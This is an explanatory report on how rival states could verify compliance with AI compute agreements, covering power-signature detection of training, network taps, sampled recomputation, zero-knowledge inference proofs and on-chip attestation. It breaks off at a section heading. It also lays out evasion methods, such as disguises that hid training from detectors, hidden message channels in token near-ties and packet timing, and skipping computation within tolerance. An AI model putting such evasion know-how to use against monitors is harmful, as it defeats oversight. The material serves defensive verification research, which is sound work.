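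A capable state might still defeat a seal or feed a camera old footage. In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya doubts that anyone will solve tamper-proofing against such an opponent soon, if ever. Cankaya therefore assumes constant physical monitoring, if necessary by vetted guards from different backgrounds.

The main cost of this regime is the idle chips. If the $3.1 billion worth of chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s become obsolete in five years, a year's shutdown wastes about $620 million. For the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the same calculation gives about $125 billion a year. Neither figure includes the cost of the buildings or of the services that customers would lose. Verifiers therefore have good reason to look for ways to let some chips run, most obviously for inference with existing models, if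 they can tell it from training.

### Links too slow for training

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. They would divide a data centre into pods of a few hundred chips, leave the fast cables inside each pod and allow only a slow link to the outside. A single pod can run a model that answers users' questions, but a large training run needs many pods to exchange results constantly.

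At four bytes per token, a link of 10 megabits per second can carry about 300,000 tokens a second, enough for a busy text service. Training a model with 100 billion weights would require the pods to exchange 200 gigabytes at a time, and each exchange would take 44 hours over the same link. If the pods exchanged results after every ten-second step, their chips would be idle almost all the time.

The low-communication training methods that make hidden sites a problem also weaken this limit. With 500 training steps between exchanges, the chips would still work only 3% of the time, but also compressing each exchange a hundredfold would raise that to 76%. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, spends much of its computation generating text, so slow links may hinder it less than ordinary training.

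A pod can also train a model by itself. At 40% of peak speed, 300 H100s would need 26 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 96 days to reach 10²⁴. Bandwidth limits are therefore much better suited to an agreement with a high threshold. They also require inspectors to check that nobody adds a fast cable later.

### Recognising training by its power use

Training produces patterns in a chip's power use that inference doesn't. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as much computation as running the examples through the model. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this pattern because users' requests start and finish at different times.

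In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and used the data to build a program that recognises training. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. At that rate, checking each chip once in a data centre with 100,000 chips doing only inference would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

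They also tried to hide training from the program. Over five rounds, they tested 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference, and retrained the program after each round. New disguises often worked at first. In the last round, the evader could study the program's inner workings, and up to 94% of the hidden training escaped detection. After retraining, the program caught every disguise it had been trained on. When it faced a disguise from that round that it had not been trained on, it detected only 43% to 87% of the hidden training. It did far better with jobs spread over several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised training. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but these tests used no more than eight.

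The results hold only if the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the chip's software could replay earlier readings from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, as described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

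Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. Their program caught at least 99% of training under three of them without having seen that disguise before. The fourth mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The program caught 48% to 88% of this training. An extra rule, which checks for a brief dip in power while the chip updates the weights, raised the figure to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the program would catch training under a new one. All their recordings also come from a single chip, and a large site with 100,000 chips would need a tamper-resistant probe on each one.

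A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The rhythm of training drifts because one overheated or faulty chip slows down all the others. A search for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar that follows a signal as it drifts. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

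Only one of the eight disguises tested worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm breaks up. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. But a day contains 288 such recordings, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, a model trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. At the upper end, a 29-day training run would take about 106 days. That is a serious delay, but a developer willing to wait might accept it.

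| Measurement | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught | The owner may be able to forge them |
| Probe on the chip's power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | Tested on one chip |
| Meter on the building's supply | At least 96% caught | At least 87% caught over a day | Tested only in simulation |

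The simulation left out batteries large enough to smooth the site's power draw completely. An owner could have an honest reason to install them, since swings in power draw are already a problem for electricity grids. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that all the chips train in step. Their method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so any other load with a similar cycle could cause a false detection.

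### Tapping the cables

Power use can suggest that a chip is training, but not which model it is training or what a permitted model is doing for its users. The data on the network cables can reveal both. In an optical cable, a simple glass splitter diverts part of the light to a network tap without interrupting the connection. Copper cables need more complicated equipment that reads the signal and resends it.

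The cost of network taps depends on which cables the verifier taps. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world, which carry requests, answers, files and operators' commands, would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Taps on the cables inside the building, which carry far more data, would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. For a $5 billion data centre, that means less than $500,000 for the outside links and $10 million to $75 million for the internal cables.

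Taps on a data centre's outside links would in principle be enough to monitor it, because everything the owner gets from the chips has to leave the building. But a cheating owner could hide messages in the timing of data packets or in the address information attached to them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that removes such hidden messages and hashes everything that passes through. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

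### Following one job through an audit

A laboratory would never let a rival government read this traffic, which contains trade secrets and customers' conversations. Cankaya's draft therefore separates recording from checking. A question that a user sends to a monitored AI service would go through the following steps:

1. The question enters a pod through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap receives a copy of both, mixed with all the other traffic.
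2. The tap calculates hashes of the data and sends only these commitments to the verifier. The owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends, and recalculates the hashes to check that it contains nothing else.
3. The owner stores the original data and keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random, including one from this job, and sends the selection through a one-way link into an isolated room in the data centre.
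5. The owner supplies the original data. Computers in the room check that it matches the hashes, run the job again to see whether it produces the same answer, and check that it followed the rules, for instance that the model was on an approved list.
6. The owner, the verifier and a third party each have their own computers in the room. If these reach the same result, a short answer leaves the room for both sides to read. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes.

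An owner who cannot produce data that matches a hash fails the audit. If rerunning a job gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers produce different results, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could cause such mismatches on purpose to extract information, since even a missing result reveals one bit. The parties would therefore agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

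### Which side trusts what

The design does not require a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya considers it almost impossible for rival states to agree on one, because a manufacturer can maliciously change a chip's material without altering its visible layout. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

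| Component | Who relies on it | Protection for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both sides | Both can inspect them, as they contain no processors |
| Network taps | The verifier | The owner checks everything they send |
| The owner's records and manifest | Neither side without checking | The verifier compares them with the hashes |
| Computers in the isolated room | Each side relies on its own | No result leaves unless they agree |
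| Fast AI chips that run the job again | Neither side | A simple, trusted computer withholds the expected answer from them |

The system also has to stop data from getting around the taps, for instance by radio or as small variations on the power line. Cankaya thinks verifiers could use shielding, filters and jamming to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying a 200-gigabyte model out of the data centre would take about 50 years. But the same leak could carry about 30 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for someone who only wanted answers from a forbidden model.

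### Cost and readiness

Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept verification only if it cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Taps on the outside links would cost far less than that. Taps inside the data centre could cost more than 1% by themselves, and the draft doesn't give a total that also includes the isolated rooms, shielding and guards.

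Some of the parts needed for this monitoring exist. The German stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to record traffic on its network, and researchers at Rice University have turned a programmable switch into a device that removes hidden messages. Amodo, an engineering company, is testing optical taps for AI data centres. It has also begun experimenting with memory wiping, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for samples back, to show that nothing else is stored there. Wiping the fast memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes, and wiping its storage drives would take several hours.

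Nobody has yet put these parts together and let experts try to break the result. The design is also better suited to inference than to training, because a pod can serve users on its own. To monitor training, verifiers would need to enclose the whole cluster or tap the cables inside it, which carry much more traffic. Cankaya suggests starting by monitoring inference and auditing finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready.

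### Deterring a cheat who must stay secret

No version of this system would catch every forbidden job, but Cankaya argues that it does not have to. An open attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. A government that wants to cheat while remaining in the agreement has the opposite problem, because a single discovery can expose it. Cankaya takes the reasoning from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay if

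chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a government would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. The verifier can then check a small random sample of jobs instead of all of them.

This works only if detection comes early enough. With a 1% chance of discovery each day, a cheat has a 60% chance of getting caught within 90 days, but only a 25% chance during a 29-day training run. A cheat could also rehearse on a replica of the system until the method worked reliably. And a government that believed a secret model would give it lasting military superiority might consider the gain larger than any penalty.

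False alarms weaken deterrence further, because a cheat is caught only if the other side acts on an alarm. Suppose the system raises an alarm for 90% of violations, but has produced so many false alarms that officials seriously investigate only one alarm in twenty. The chance of getting caught falls to 4.5%, and cheating becomes worthwhile again in the example above. Several readers made this objection in comments on the draft, and one suggested that a cheat need not avoid alarms, only cause the kind that verifiers have learned to ignore.

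The problem is worse when applying a rule takes judgement, as in deciding whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud. Cankaya would have AI programs make a first assessment in such cases. Checking whether a model is on an approved list gives a definite answer, so alarms there should be rare once the technical faults are fixed. Deterrence should therefore work better for limits on training and lists of permitted models than for bans on particular uses. Cankaya accepts that the parties would need an agreed way to tell errors from cheating, but the draft does not provide one.

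Monitoring could also miss chips hidden inside a declared site. An owner could list a thousand working chips as broken and run them in a storeroom, without connecting them to a tapped cable. They would draw about 1 MW, or 1% of the power of a 100 MW site. Kimpson and colleagues tested their meter on training jobs that made up 20% or more of the load, so nobody knows whether it would detect one this small. The hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and an employee could carry the finished model out on a memory card.

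Ten thousand hidden chips would be much easier to notice, since they would use 10% of the site's power, and even they would need 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. To find smaller numbers, the verifier would still depend on physical checks. Cankaya's plan includes constant monitoring of the perimeter and of everyone who enters or leaves, but it does not address how to track chips in the first place. When a reader pointed this out, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important and said its solutions were more political than technical.

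### How six layers cover each other's weaknesses

Each method has gaps, so Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, propose combining the three layers that rely on people with three technical layers in or around the chips. They consider the six layers largely independent.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Main weakness | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has been running | The manufacturer or an attacker may have compromised the chip | Taps and sensors outside the chip |
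| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared jobs | Chips that are not connected to a tapped cable | Power sensors, staff |
| Power and other physical sensors | More computing than the owner has declared | They do not show what the extra computing was for | Taps, chip records |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about | The staff may be loyal or afraid | All the technical layers |
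| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | People can lie | Records from taps and chips |
| National intelligence | Secret orders, purchases and sites | Other countries cannot easily check it | Evidence that both sides hold |

If an operator hid chips in a storeroom, network taps would miss them and the power meter might too, but the electrician who wired the room would know it was there. If the electrician reported it, inspectors could go straight to the room without having to reveal any intelligence source.

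However, the layers are not fully independent. Taps and physical sensors both need secure computers to analyse their data, and both are useless if the guards let someone tamper with them. A government that controlled the guards could defeat both layers, and might also intimidate whistleblowers.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, and concluded that any one of the layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They based this on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on tests of working systems. They also expect the three technical layers to remain vulnerable to cheating until much more research is done, including attempts by independent teams to defeat them.

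## Re-running and proving declared computations

The audit in Cankaya's design tests a claim about work that the verifier never saw. It re-runs a sample of that work, a method researchers call recomputation. The verifier could instead ask the owner for a cryptographic proof that the declared inputs lead to the declared outputs.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training

Yonadav Shavit worked out a detailed version for training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. His scheme has five steps:

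1. From time to time, each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and logs a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the data, the settings, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their logs.
4. For each hash in the logs, the developer hands over the transcript of a run that contains the matching weights.
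5. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the developer's. The verifier repeats this for other segments of the run.

A developer could submit an honest transcript of a small permitted run and leave out a forbidden one. A verifier can detect the omission from the chip logs, because the forbidden run leaves hashes there that match no permitted transcript.

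The last step builds on proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021 in which the verifier accepts small differences between the original and the rerun. Attackers soon exploited that tolerance. If two checkpoints are closer together than the tolerance, the second passes the check regardless of what happened between them. A forger can therefore take a finished model and invent a long series of checkpoints leading to it, each within the tolerance of the one before. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) collects such attacks.

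In the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a repair in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer must start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, and must commit to the data and its order in advance. They reported that their tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

The chip logs are the other weak point, because an owner who controls a chip's software can falsify them. Cankaya's design relies on network taps instead, but still uses checkpoints. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives an example of a possible rule, under which developers would commit to all checkpoints and the training data between them. An independent body would hold the hashes without seeing the contents.

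### How many pieces to check

The verifier can re-run a random sample of the declared work rather than all of it. If a fraction *f* of the work is false, *n* random checks have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of catching at least one false piece, which is the same formula as for missing chips.

The smallest fraction that matters depends on the size of the site. The second column of this table shows how much forbidden training the owner of a site with 100,000 H100s could pass off as permitted work in 29 days.

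| False share of the work | Hidden training | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 |
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10²³ FLOP | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10²² FLOP | about 30,000 |

A few hundred checks would therefore be enough to enforce even the strictest proposed ban if three assumptions hold. The owner must commit to the records before learning which pieces the verifier will pick. The pieces must contain roughly equal amounts of computation. The verifier must also detect every false piece it checks. If it detects only half of them, it needs twice as many checks.

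Honest work must also pass the checks. If technical faults make one honest piece in a thousand fail, 3,000 checks of an honest site will produce about three failures. A verifier would expect the same number from a site that had no faults but falsified 0.1% of its work.

The owner also must not control the random choice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which a hash of the provider's own records selects the pieces, so that no verifier has to be present. A cheating provider can then change a detail in its records, draw a new sample and repeat until the sample misses the false work. If half the work is false, five pieces picked by an outsider expose the cheating 97% of the time. To withstand 2⁶⁴ private attempts, Song's system needs 105 pieces in each of three groups. The chance of passing one group is then 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, and the chance of passing it at least once in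 2⁶⁴ attempts is still less than one in a trillion. Verifiers who supply their own random numbers can check far fewer pieces.

### Why the same job can give different numbers

Recomputation is complicated because repeating a job often gives a different result. Computers round decimal numbers after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

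An AI chip splits long sums among its processing units and then combines the parts. The split depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch (the group of requests the chip processes together), so the same sum can give slightly different results. A language model chooses each token by comparing scores, and a tiny difference can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed choice changes every later token.

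Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same question to a model 1,000 times, with settings that should always select the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers, mainly because the batch size kept changing. After they rewrote the affected routines so that a request's result no longer depended on the rest of its batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. Their early version took about 60% longer to run. Thinking Machines has since reported that deterministic software adds 5% overhead to its training runs, and DeepSeek describes the overhead of its own deterministic software as minimal.

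A verifier may not need special software. Ordinary inference programs can reproduce their results bit for bit if the job runs on the same type of chip with the same batches, so the owner would have to record which requests shared a batch. An open-source emulator can also reproduce one Nvidia GPU's results bit for bit on a different model of GPU, so the verifier need not own every type of chip.

When a computation can be repeated exactly, its rounding errors are evidence of how it was run. If the owner secretly added a request to a batch or changed the software, the last digits of the declared results might not match those from the re-run.

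### What a tolerance lets through

When a computation can't be repeated exactly, the verifier has to accept results that are close enough. *TopLoc* (2025) presents a fingerprint of a model's intermediate results that still works when the GPU or the order of addition differs. A verifier with a copy of the model recalculates these results and checks that they are close to the originals.

Another method, DiFR, works from the text alone. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, and the verifier compares each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, DiFR needs 300 tokens to detect a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. At that length, the compressed model's output looks more suspicious than the declared model's in more than 999 of 1,000 comparisons. A variant that also compares intermediate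 results needs only two tokens.

A compressed model matters to an agreement because it needs less compute to run than the full model. An owner who declares the full model but serves the compressed one can use the spare chips for something else.

A cheat can also skip work while keeping outputs within the tolerance. In attention, the part of the calculation that compares each token with earlier ones, many comparisons hardly affect the result. Song found that leaving these out could save 12% to 15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, while every output stayed within normal rounding error. Recording one more intermediate value lowered the second range to 19% to 37%. These are upper limits, since a real cheat would first have to find out which comparisons to skip. But in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a 34% saving would free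 3,400 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days.

A cheat can also use near-ties between tokens to send a secret message. If honest rounding could have produced either of two tokens, the verifier has to accept both, and the cheat can send one bit by choosing between them. If this happened at one token in a hundred in a service that produces 300,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry 3,000 bits a second, comparable to the leaks that Cankaya thinks shielding cannot eliminate. That is too slow to copy out a large model but fast enough for short texts. If the verifier can repeat the computation exactly, the channel closes, because only one token is correct.

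### Why training is harder to spot-check

A verifier can check one chatbot reply without looking at any other. The model can process all the tokens in a finished reply at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Inference takes about two FLOP per weight per token, so rechecking 3,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each from a model with 100 billion weights takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is equivalent to 25 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, although the model needs several chips to fit into memory.

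The pieces of a training run are far larger, because every step involves the whole cluster. If 100,000 H100s take ten seconds per step, each step uses 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a 29-day run has about 250,000 steps. A verifier with 1,000 H100s would need 17 minutes to repeat one step and 35 days to repeat 3,000. Repeating 3,000 steps would use 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the strictest proposed limit on a training run.

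The verifier could instead check one chip's share of a step, but this requires a record of what the other chips sent to it. That record has to come from taps on the cables inside the cluster.

When checking a model's reply, the verifier can feed in the declared text before each token, so a rounding difference at one token doesn't affect the next. But in training, each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can grow. The verifier must therefore either keep the segments short, which requires the developer to store many checkpoints, or reproduce the training exactly.

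Small training runs can be repeated exactly across different chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this on three types of Nvidia GPU. They calculated with extra digits and recorded how the original run rounded borderline numbers. But their largest model had 117 million weights, about a thousandth of the 100 billion in the example.

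Every re-run segment can match the transcript even if the first checkpoint came from a secretly trained model, in which case the transcript would show only a fraction of the computation behind the final weights. The verifier therefore has to trace the run back to random starting weights or to another model with a verified history. The verifier also has to check where the training data came from, since a forbidden model may have written it. To re-run any segment, the verifier's computers need the developer's data and code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

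### How a proof can be cheaper to check than the work

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid handing over those secrets. Cryptographers can make such proofs quick to check because testing an answer is often much less work than finding it.

A test published by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s gives a simple example. Suppose the owner of a computer claims that A × B = C, where each letter stands for a square table of numbers with 10,000 rows. Calculating the product in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare

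A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*

This takes only 300 million multiplications. If the claim is true, the two results are equal. If even one number in C is wrong, they almost certainly differ, because the owner did not know *r* when calculating C.

Most of the work in a language model consists of such products. In Freivalds's test the verifier sees all three tables, while newer proof systems let the owner commit to the weights and keep them secret. The newer systems only work with equations that hold exactly. Ordinary rounding would make the two results above differ slightly even if the owner was honest, so most of these systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers.

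### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces zero-knowledge proofs for a large language model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with AI pacing requirements. A user would go through the following steps:

1. The provider calculates a commitment to the model's weights and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat it.
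2. The user sends a question and receives an answer.
3. The provider generates a proof that the answer follows from the question and the committed weights.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment, without the weights and without a GPU.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

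| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary software | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The comparison in the last row is with vLLM, a common inference program, and covers only prompt processing, not the slower generation of new text.

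FlashProve is far faster than earlier systems. At 110 tokens a second, it needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In early 2025 *TopLoc* put the time for an older method at 23 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens and another 18 days to check it.

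An overhead of 70 to 95 times still rules out proving every answer on a large service, but the sampling formula also applies to proofs. If the provider committed to all its answers and then proved one in a thousand, chosen by the verifier, the extra GPU time would be 7% to 9.5% of the time spent on prompt processing. That is within the 10% of hardware cost that Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept. For a million answers, the thousand proofs would give a 95% chance of exposing a provider who had falsified 0.3% of the answers.

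Rival governments would also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team wrote a fast checker in C++ for everyday use and a slower one in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They proved in Lean that the slow checker accepts only statements covered by their security theorem, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. The Lean proof does not cover the fast checker, and the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Since the specification is public, each government could write its own checker.

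### The mismatch with ordinary inference

FlashProve's proofs apply to the whole-number version of the model, which sometimes chooses different tokens from the version that companies normally run. Solberg reports that the two disagreed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if disagreements are independent across positions, a 100-token reply has a 0.932¹⁰⁰ chance of matching throughout, which is less than one in a thousand. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model, and none matched at every position.

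An honest provider with ordinary software therefore could not prove its answers under the exact rule. FlashProve also offers a looser rule that accepts some deviation from the top-scoring token, but this again leaves room for cheating. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request. Ticong writes that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed.

The prototype also falls short of a real service in other ways. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, supports only mixture-of-experts models and does not cover random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. It hides the weights but not the model's structure, and Infobae notes that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. Anthropic describes the published code as an unmaintained research artefact.

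Two other projects from November 2026 address the mismatch in opposite ways. In Solberg's system, Sable, the provider serves the whole-number model itself. Sable proves complete replies, including the random sampling, for contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. For Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion weights, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for about 6 cents.

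Providers would lose some speed and accuracy by doing this. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's serving program generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version. The whole-number model ranked the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The more serious problem is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

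Song's system leaves the ordinary inference software unchanged. It records intermediate results, draws a random sample of them and proves that each sampled piece is within a permitted rounding error. On five models, Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of the main calculations. But under the default settings, a provider who skips just under half of the computation in every reply can pass. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that could free enough chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Lowering the share a provider can skip to 10% would require about 2,000 samples instead of 315, and each proof would take 6.6 times as much work.

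Song is an independent researcher, and outside experts have had little time to examine this work. The largest complete proof of a reply is for a model with 4 billion weights, and it used a development version with very few samples. Song has not yet proved that the fastest version keeps the weights secret.

| Method | Does the verifier need the weights? | What it can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
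| Re-running | Yes, at least inside an isolated room | Any declared job | About the same as the original, for each piece checked |
| FlashProve | No | Whole-number model, up to 1,024 tokens | 70 to 95 times prompt processing |
| Sable | No, but many proofs would reveal them | Whole-number model, full replies of up to 16,384 tokens | 41 to 50 times inference |
| FlashProve-Next | No | Random pieces of ordinary inference | Grows with the number of pieces |

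Re-running a computation takes much less compute than proving it, so proofs make most sense where the owner refuses to let the weights into a room that a rival helped to build. All three proof systems cover inference only. If proving a training run took as many times the original computation as Solberg's proofs do, the same chips would need between three and four years to prove a 29-day run in full. A developer could prove only a sample of the steps, but someone would first have to build a proof system for training on that scale.

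### Work that nobody declared

A valid proof connects an answer to a commitment, but the commitment is only as informative as the verifier's knowledge of the model behind it. Ticong notes that customers need to get the commitment from a party they trust. Under an agreement, that party could be the body that keeps the list of approved models. The proof would still not show how the developer trained the model, so a secretly trained model could pass if it got onto the list.

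A proof also does not identify the machine that did the work. Song acknowledges that the system proves the provider has a correct record of the computation, not which GPU performed it. A provider could generate the answers on one set of chips, prove them on a second and train a forbidden model on a third.

Verifiers could look for such a model by comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done. At 40% of peak speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Suppose the owner declares inference jobs totalling 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and every sampled job passes. The other 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have been lost to idle time or inefficient software, but it would also have been enough to train DeepSeek-R1.

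The verifier can narrow this gap by running sample jobs on identical chips and timing them. If a job took two seconds on the owner's machine but takes one in the test, the owner has to explain the difference. Some of the difference will always have an innocent explanation, because inference chips often wait for requests and rarely reach 40% of their peak speed while generating text. Amodo is testing memory wiping, which fills a chip's spare memory with the verifier's random data to leave no room for a second model. Both checks apply only to chips that the verifier knows about.

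## Security features built into the chip

Taps, power meters and re-runs all examine a chip from outside. Every instruction and every weight passes through the chip, so a record made there could be far more complete. Cloud companies already use on-chip security features to assure customers that nobody else can read their data. Baker and colleagues think such features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of their six layers of verification. However, the party under inspection keeps the chip in its own building, and that party's rival may have designed it.

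### How a chip could report what it runs

Secure boot controls which software can start. Gloria Z (2026) describes the sequence in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. When a machine powers on, it runs a small program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the chip. That program checks the signature on the next layer of software and stops if the signature is wrong. Each layer can check the next in the same way. The chip can also hash each program before it starts and add the hash to a record that later software cannot erase.

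The chip signs this record with its secret key to produce an attestation. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the key, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Confidential computing protects a program from the machine's owner by running it in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for use in a calculation. An administrator who controls the operating system therefore sees only encrypted data.

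Suppose a company declares that a server runs one approved model and nothing else. The three features would work together like this:

1. The server starts the declared program in an isolated area and records its hash.
2. The program collects a similar report from each AI chip in the server and sets up an encrypted link to it.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old statement.
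4. The server signs the hashes, the firmware versions and the random number with its secret key. (Firmware is the low-level software that operates the hardware.)
5. The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of a program whose source code it has reviewed.

Nvidia's H100 already has an isolated area on the AI chip itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it the most relevant product for that reason. The same study concludes that reporting workloads to a regulator still needs research and development. Apple, WhatsApp and Google have designed private AI services around isolated areas, in which the user's software checks the attestation before it opens an encrypted connection. Gloria Z hopes that inspectors could make the same check, so that customers' demand for privacy would pay for much of the work.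 Google and Amazon rent out isolated areas, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither offers them through Vertex AI or Bedrock, their services for selling access to AI models.

A signed statement of what software started also proves less than a statement of what ran. If the hash leaves out an important setting, the owner could use that setting to switch off a safety check, and the hash would stay the same. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's design.

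More seriously, the statement describes only one program, not the whole machine. The owner can start a second isolated area for a forbidden model, and the first cannot detect it. One per cent of a data centre with 10,000 H100s is 100 chips, enough to reach the strictest proposal's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 290 days. Inspectors would still have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done.

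### Lucid Computing's yes-or-no answer

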